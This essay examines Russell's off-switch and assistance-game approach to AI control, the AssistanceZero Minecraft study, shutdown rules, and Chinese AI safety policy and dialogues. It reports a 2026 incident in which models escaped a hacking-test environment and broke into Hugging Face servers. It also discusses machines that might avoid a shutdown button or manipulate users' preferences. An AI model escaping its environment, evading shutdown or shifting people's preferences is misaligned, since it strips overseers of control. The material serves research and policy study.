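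Preferences that change over time are harder still to handle. Russell asks whether a machine should serve a person's preferences of 2022, those she will have in 2035 or some average of the two. A machine might also change people's preferences to make its task easier, as in his social media example. The mathematics cannot rule this out, because it treats her preferences, θ, as fixed and so assumes that nothing the machine does can change them. Nobody has a full reply to this objection, and Russell does not claim to have one.

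### What "provably" can cover

*Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Cheng's account of a talk Russell gave in Oxford in February 2025, describes provably beneficial AI as systems whose actions people can bound and control with mathematical guarantees. The guarantees are conditional. It is possible to prove that waiting is the best choice if the person never errs and the machine's beliefs are accurate. It may also be possible to prove that software carries out the calculation correctly. But neither proof can show that real people resemble the person in the model, or that Θ contains what they want.

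The equation for lift has the same limitation, but engineers can use a wind tunnel to test the equation's assumptions about air. Nobody has a comparable test for a model of human preferences.

"Beneficial" also means beneficial on average. In the off-switch example, a machine facing someone who errs 10 per cent of the time should still wait, because waiting is worth 15.4 on average. But in 4 per cent of cases, U is negative and the person wrongly allows the action, so the machine does harm. A good average would not be very reassuring if the worst outcomes were catastrophic.

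Large language models are a more basic problem, because they have no explicit Θ or P₀. Many developers adjust them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that human raters prefer. A model may write that it is unsure what a user wants, but nobody can identify a set of probabilities inside it that controls what it does, so the off-switch theorem cannot be applied to it directly. Russell said in 2024 that training language models to imitate human beings is even worse than trying to write objectives down, according to ITU's *AI Governance Day*, a report by the UN's telecommunications agency.

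### A test in Minecraft

Even a complete and correct assistance game may be too hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that finding the best strategies amounts to a planning problem for a single player who cannot see everything. The problem has one hidden state for each combination of a world state in S and a possible preference in Θ, so a hundred world states and a thousand possible preferences make 100,000 hidden states. For years researchers solved only toy versions, with fewer than 20 possible goals.

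*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Russell co-wrote, studies a much larger game. A person builds a house with help from an AI assistant in a version of the block-building game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells. Only the person can see the plan, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Both players gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose one for each mistake.

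PPO, a standard learning method, did badly. Most of the assistant's guesses early in training were wrong and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. The researchers then tried rewarding it only for the blocks it placed itself, which helped a little. They noted that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place more blocks.

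AssistanceZero separates predicting the person's plan from deciding how to help. One neural network estimates which block belongs in each cell, predicts the person's next move, suggests actions for the assistant and estimates how well the task is going. A search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero uses these estimates to explore possible futures before the assistant moves. Because playing millions of practice games with people would be impractical, the assistant trained with a simulated builder. The researchers based this builder on 18 recorded sessions with five people and added planning to make it about as competent as those people.

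The table gives results for houses not used to train the assistants. The imitation-trained assistant first learned to predict a builder's moves and then to copy an expert human helper, much as developers train chatbots on example answers.

| Simulated builder working with | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation-trained assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
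| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then each built one house several times, alone and with different helpers, without being told which helper they had. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and an expert human 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When someone removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the other wrong ones.

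This is good evidence that the calculations are no longer hopeless, and that an assistant unsure of the goal can learn from small corrections. It is much weaker evidence about control. The assistant had no off switch to protect and nothing to gain by resisting, and it was tested on houses from the same collection as its training houses. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not compare it with full RLHF, which is difficult to apply to a two-player game.

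They sketch how the method might apply to language models. Messages would be the actions, and a written description of a task would be θ. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask questions and less reason to deceive the user, because fooling the user would not fool the judge. But the assistant would depend on two more language models that nobody can fully explain, so the sketch offers better incentives without proving that the assistant would behave well.

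### Deference as a rule

Companies can also tell a model to accept being switched off. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

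The two approaches lead to different actions when the machine is confident and the person is unreliable. If the machine is sure that U is 10 and estimates that she errs 40 per cent of the time, it should go ahead according to the off-switch game but stop according to a rule. The rule will sometimes prevent a good action, but it does not depend on how reliable the machine estimates itself or her to be.

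Suppose, in Carey's example, that engineers hard-code the machine that might have the sign error to obey a shutdown order. The person first orders the safe action. A working machine obeys and earns 1. A faulty one starts to take the risky action, so she shuts it down and it earns 0. This raises the average from a negative value to 0.9. Carey would therefore rather rely on one small, verified component than on the correctness of everything the machine believes about human preferences.

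The advantage disappears if the faulty machine can avoid the button before she presses it. Carey considers rewarding the machine for shutting down, but a large reward makes even a working machine shut down when it should be useful. A reward equal to what the machine would otherwise have received fails if avoiding the button brings even the slightest gain. A written code is also weaker than Carey's hard-coded component, because Microsoft would have to train its models to follow it, and training does not guarantee that they will.

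In *The Oversight Game* (2025), a machine repeatedly chooses whether to act alone or ask for oversight. Its learned rewards give it a reason to ask, so it need not be uncertain about what the person wants. This extends the off-switch game to longer tasks, but the machine defers only as reliably as those rewards teach it to. A designer could combine a shutdown rule with the uncertainty Russell proposed, so that the rule catches some errors in the machine's beliefs and the uncertainty helps in situations the rule does not cover. A faulty machine that finds a way around the button would still defeat both.

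## What followed in China and between Chinese and Western scientists

The first news from the forum was mostly about Sam Altman. Trivium China's *The better AI angels of our nature* (2023), a briefing published the following Monday, led with his call for the United States and China to find common ground on AI. An earlier Global Times report did not mention Russell. Readers in China who relied on the headlines would have learned that famous Western figures were worried, but little about Russell's reasons for concern.

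On 12 June the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged people to take the warnings seriously, but some who heard them were unconvinced. A Chinese commentator then wrote, in an essay on US–China AI talks translated by CSIS, that the idea of superintelligent AI wiping out humanity had "a certain color of science fiction and romanticism", and that AI had not yet shown destructive power comparable to nuclear weapons. The commentator still wanted both countries to take responsibility for governing AI, partly because the rest of the world expected it of them.

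In July the government published the final version of its rules on generative AI, which was less restrictive than an earlier draft. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that the final rules gave equal weight to development and safety, and that the evaluations they required were mainly meant to keep politically sensitive content out of a model's answers. The first major Chinese AI rules after Russell's visit therefore did not deal with the subject of his keynote.

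### The two meanings of *anquan*

"Safety" in those rules translates *anquan* (安全), which can also mean security. Sheehan points out that Chinese writers use it for the extreme risks discussed at the forum, for protecting models against hackers and for censoring political content. When a Chinese official promises *anquan* evaluations, the tests might check whether a model helps people make chemical weapons or whether it criticises the Communist Party.

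For years Party leaders had called for AI that was "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Sheehan thinks from the context that they mostly meant national security and China's own control over the technology, though the wording resembles Russell's control problem. A less ambiguous phrase, "under human control", appeared in the science ministry's 2021 guidelines, and Xi Jinping adopted it in October 2023 in his Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of China's principles. The phrase sets a goal but doesn't specify what companies must do.

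### The scientists' dialogues

In October 2023, four months after the forum, Russell and Yao convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS) with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. The non-profit FAR.AI organised the meeting at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, with Russell's Berkeley centre as a partner (*Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*, FAR.AI, 2023). BAAI's chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, also took part, along with Tegmark and Zeng Yi.

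CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives their joint statement in English and Chinese. The signatories believed that AI might threaten human existence within decades and that future systems might escape human control altogether. They asked governments to:

- require registration of models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies;
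- monitor large data centres and keep track of AI incidents;
- make developers of the most advanced models submit to independent audits;
- set red lines, meaning limits that no system may cross, and shut down every copy of a system that crosses one.

Developers would have to show regulators, during training and before release, that their most advanced systems would not cross the red lines. "If they cannot do that, they cannot build or deploy their systems," Russell said. The signatories also wanted leading companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

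This is much more specific than anything Wallstreetcn reported from Beijing. Like Russell's comparison with aircraft, it puts the burden of proof on the developer, but a company could comply without adopting his technical remedy, a machine that is uncertain what people want. The statement also warns that even aligned AI could weaken or disempower existing institutions, which is close to Yao's worry in June.

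Nobody at Ditchley could commit the Chinese government to the open-source clause, which would have been awkward for China because many leading developers there publish their models for anyone to copy.

The second dialogue took place in Beijing in March 2024 and produced a statement on red lines. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, reports that the participants included Zhang Hongjiang and Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's I-AIIG and advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Russell and Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, both signed the statement. Two months later Zhipu became the first Chinese company to join the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that leading developers made at a summit in Seoul.

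### What the government endorsed

The British government held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Beijing sent Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister who had spoken at the BAAI conference. China, the United States, the European Union and 26 other parties signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". China's signature is weak evidence that its government was alarmed, because the declaration imposed no new duties. Beijing may also have signed to secure a role in global rule-making, since Chinese officials had often complained that other countries might leave them out.

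The Party went further in July 2024, when its leaders called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" at the Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for five years. The word in the Chinese text is again *anquan*, but here the context makes its meaning clearer. The clause appears in a passage on public security, near disaster relief, food and drug safety, and protection against biological hazards. Sheehan infers that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind, since a different part of the document deals with AI-generated content.

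That inference seems sound, but it doesn't show that they were thinking of machines escaping control. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations. A later article in *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, did call for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping large general-purpose models controllable, but its author was a provincial official from Jiangsu.

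By then some Chinese scientists wanted a national body like the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had announced at Bletchley. Singer and colleagues trace the first public sign of this to the June 2024 BAAI conference, a year after Russell's keynote. Tegmark raised the idea on a panel, and several Chinese panellists welcomed it. For months afterwards, rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed to become the Chinese institute.

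The result was the China AI Safety and Development Association, which debuted in Paris in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, BAAI and research bodies under the industry ministry. Yao, Xue and Zeng helped build it, as did Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Its Chinese name puts development before safety, the reverse of the English order, perhaps to suit the two audiences.

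The British institute tests advanced models and had a budget of £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. In mid-2025 Singer and colleagues found no separate staff or budget at the Chinese association, and few signs that it would test anything itself. Its website was only in English. They concluded that its main job was to represent China abroad, and that the government probably backed it chiefly to take part in global discussions. They also believed the people running it were sincerely worried about catastrophe.

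Growth was the other priority. Policy advisers in China often repeat a Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. Carnegie Endowment (2025) says the release of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that rivalled the best in the world, gave leaders new confidence early that year. They urged local governments to adopt AI faster and promised better AI laws. A government can want growth, a seat at international meetings and protection from disaster, but these goals conflict when protection would slow a Chinese company down. Singer and colleagues had not yet seen the association's work lead to strict safety tests of Chinese models.

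In December 2024 seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed commitments to set up safety teams and test their models. An industry alliance had drawn up the commitments under the industry ministry's guidance. Five more companies had joined by July 2025, when a revised version added the misuse of AI in high-risk settings. The revised version did not define the "frontier" risks that companies were supposed to prevent, and the published accounts of how they were keeping their commitments remained generic.

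### Russell in Shanghai, July 2025

Russell returned to China for the fourth dialogue, held in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, and stayed for the World AI Conference that followed. *"AI教父"辛顿, 姚期智等科学家* (Gu Yu 古雨, 2025) names him among the signatories of the dialogue's "Shanghai Consensus", along with Yao, Hinton and Bengio. The consensus concentrated on alignment and human control, whereas the Beijing statement had dealt mainly with defining, assessing and governing risks.

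Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that earlier statements placed most of the danger in the future, whereas this one warned that some existing systems already showed an ability and a tendency to undermine their makers' control. The signatories asked developers for assurances of safety and governments for red lines, with compliance that others could verify. They also called for research on AI that is "safe by design". Russell had described his own programme in almost the same words in the abstract of his 2022 Tsinghua talk, but other researchers use the phrase for quite different methods.

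At the conference he shared a panel with Yao and Zhou Bowen, the director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. Besides warning Yicai about an arms race, he said that AI that people could trust to act safely in the long run was "the only technology that has value". He also said that investment in AI was so large that a bubble might burst if returns came slowly, and that AGI could put many educated people out of work. He thought society would struggle if AI removed the incentives that had kept it stable for centuries.

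Officials were paying attention to safety too. The Politburo had held a study session on AI in April. The official summary referred to "unprecedented risks and challenges" and included proposals for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response systems. Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed the Politburo, told the Shanghai conference that AI directing its own training might develop beyond what people could predict or control. Huang and Gao had made the same intelligence-explosion argument in their 2021 paper.

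Zhou's laboratory had begun to turn such concerns into technical work. With Concordia AI, it published a framework for managing severe risks, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception, and AI research that runs without human control. Its researchers then tested 18 leading models for signs that they were approaching the framework's limits. Another of its projects aims to formally verify code written by AI, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. This is the closest Chinese parallel to Russell's interest in guarantees, but it checks what a model produces without addressing the model's objectives.

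### Warnings and rivalry in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's servers while taking a test of hacking skills. The models had no direct internet access, but they escaped the test environment and targeted Hugging Face because they guessed it might hold material about the test. In *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?*, a commentary on the website of the Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) compared them to an exam candidate who climbs out of the room to search the teacher's desk for the answers.

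Zhong explained the incident much as Russell would, saying that the models acted without malice, pursuing one goal and removing whatever stood in the way. But Zhong credited the idea to Bostrom, who imagined a machine that turns the whole Earth into paperclips, and also cited Hinton, Musk and LeCun without mentioning Russell. Unlike Russell, Zhong wanted people to give AI reasonable goals and suitable limits on what it may do, which is the standard model with more careful engineering.

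*Qiushi* printed a more authoritative warning on 16 November. In *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals people did not expect and could even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet, and adds that some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

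The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay. Qing Yuan gives comparable space to the gap between rich and poor countries, citing World Bank figures that a few developed countries hold 87 per cent of large models and 91 per cent of the industry's venture capital. The proposed remedies are modest for a threat to human survival and do not include slowing AI development. The essay's final part, which *Qiushi* reissued on its website on 27 November, calls for laws, unspecified red lines and the same monitoring and emergency systems that the Politburo had discussed in 2025. Qing Yuan recommends that countries begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, and build trust from there.

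That question had become part of the rivalry between the US and China two months earlier, in September. Dario Amodei called for a slower pace, but also for tighter controls on chip exports so that American companies would keep their lead over China. China's foreign ministry accused him of "fearmongering". Chinese experts told the Global Times that Americans on both sides of the argument wanted to contain China (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*).

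Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, argue that it is a mistake to conclude that China had rejected the idea outright. Similar appeals by Altman and others in June and July had drawn some press coverage in China but no official attack. In September, officials reacted mainly to what Amodei wrote about the Communist Party. Outside government, Sheehan and Zhuang found mostly scepticism about his motives and about whether a slowdown could work. Some influential policy advisers told them privately that they were increasingly worried and were interested in pacing.

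Unlike the pause letter of 2023, Amodei's plan required China to stay behind, so support for it would have cost Chinese laboratories something.

*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that after Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the White House announced a US-China dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither side promised to slow down. On 20 November, a day after the two presidents met again in Shenzhen, Donald Trump said they would set up "joint guardrails". China's short record of the meeting adds little.

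Chinese companies are moving towards the kind of AI that Zheng warned about. Zhipu, whose chief executive had signed the Beijing red lines, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's speech at the 2026 World AI Conference could not tell whether possible restrictions on foreign access to China's open models reflected fear of misaligned AI or fear of losing Chinese know-how to other countries.

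### Did the talk bring these arguments to China?

Two facts support the view that it did. The forum devoted a full day to the dangers of advanced AI at one of China's leading AI conferences, where the subject had previously been marginal. Russell and Yao, who had shared a stage there in June, also convened a dialogue in October, and BAAI's chairman took part.

But Chinese scientists had been discussing catastrophic risks since the late 2010s, well before the forum. BAAI's dean had published on them in 2021, and Yao had been raising AI safety in public since about 2020. Russell had lectured to Yao's institute seven months before the forum. The audience in June may have been larger and more receptive, but ChatGPT is enough to explain that. It made the subject urgent in China and the West at the same time, and probably accounts for both the forum and the interest in what its speakers said.

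Analysts of this history do not single out the talk. Sheehan treats the forum as one sign of a debate that ChatGPT set off, and does not name Russell. Singer and colleagues emphasise the extinction statement of May 2023, the Bletchley summit and the persistence of Chinese advocates. They link only one foreign speaker's remarks to a later institution, those of Tegmark on the 2024 panel. Their silence about Russell does not prove that he had no effect, since private conversations rarely leave a record, but anyone who claims that he did would need to provide evidence.

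Yao's change in emphasis is the most suggestive evidence. In June 2023 he treated people's own conflicts as a higher priority than controlling machines. At the World AI Conference in July 2024, Singer and colleagues report, he compared advanced AI to a "new species" far stronger than humans and warned that humanity would be eliminated if people did nothing. This is very close to Russell's gorilla problem. But Yao still named malicious people as one source of the danger, and by then he had also spent months working with Hinton and Bengio, who made similar arguments.

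Russell's influence is easier to see in the dialogues he helped found. They gave Yao, Xue and Zhang Hongjiang a regular place to negotiate specific proposals with Western scientists, and Yao and Xue later helped build the Chinese association. No record shows whether the idea for the dialogues came out of the meeting in Beijing or whether Russell and Yao would have started them anyway.
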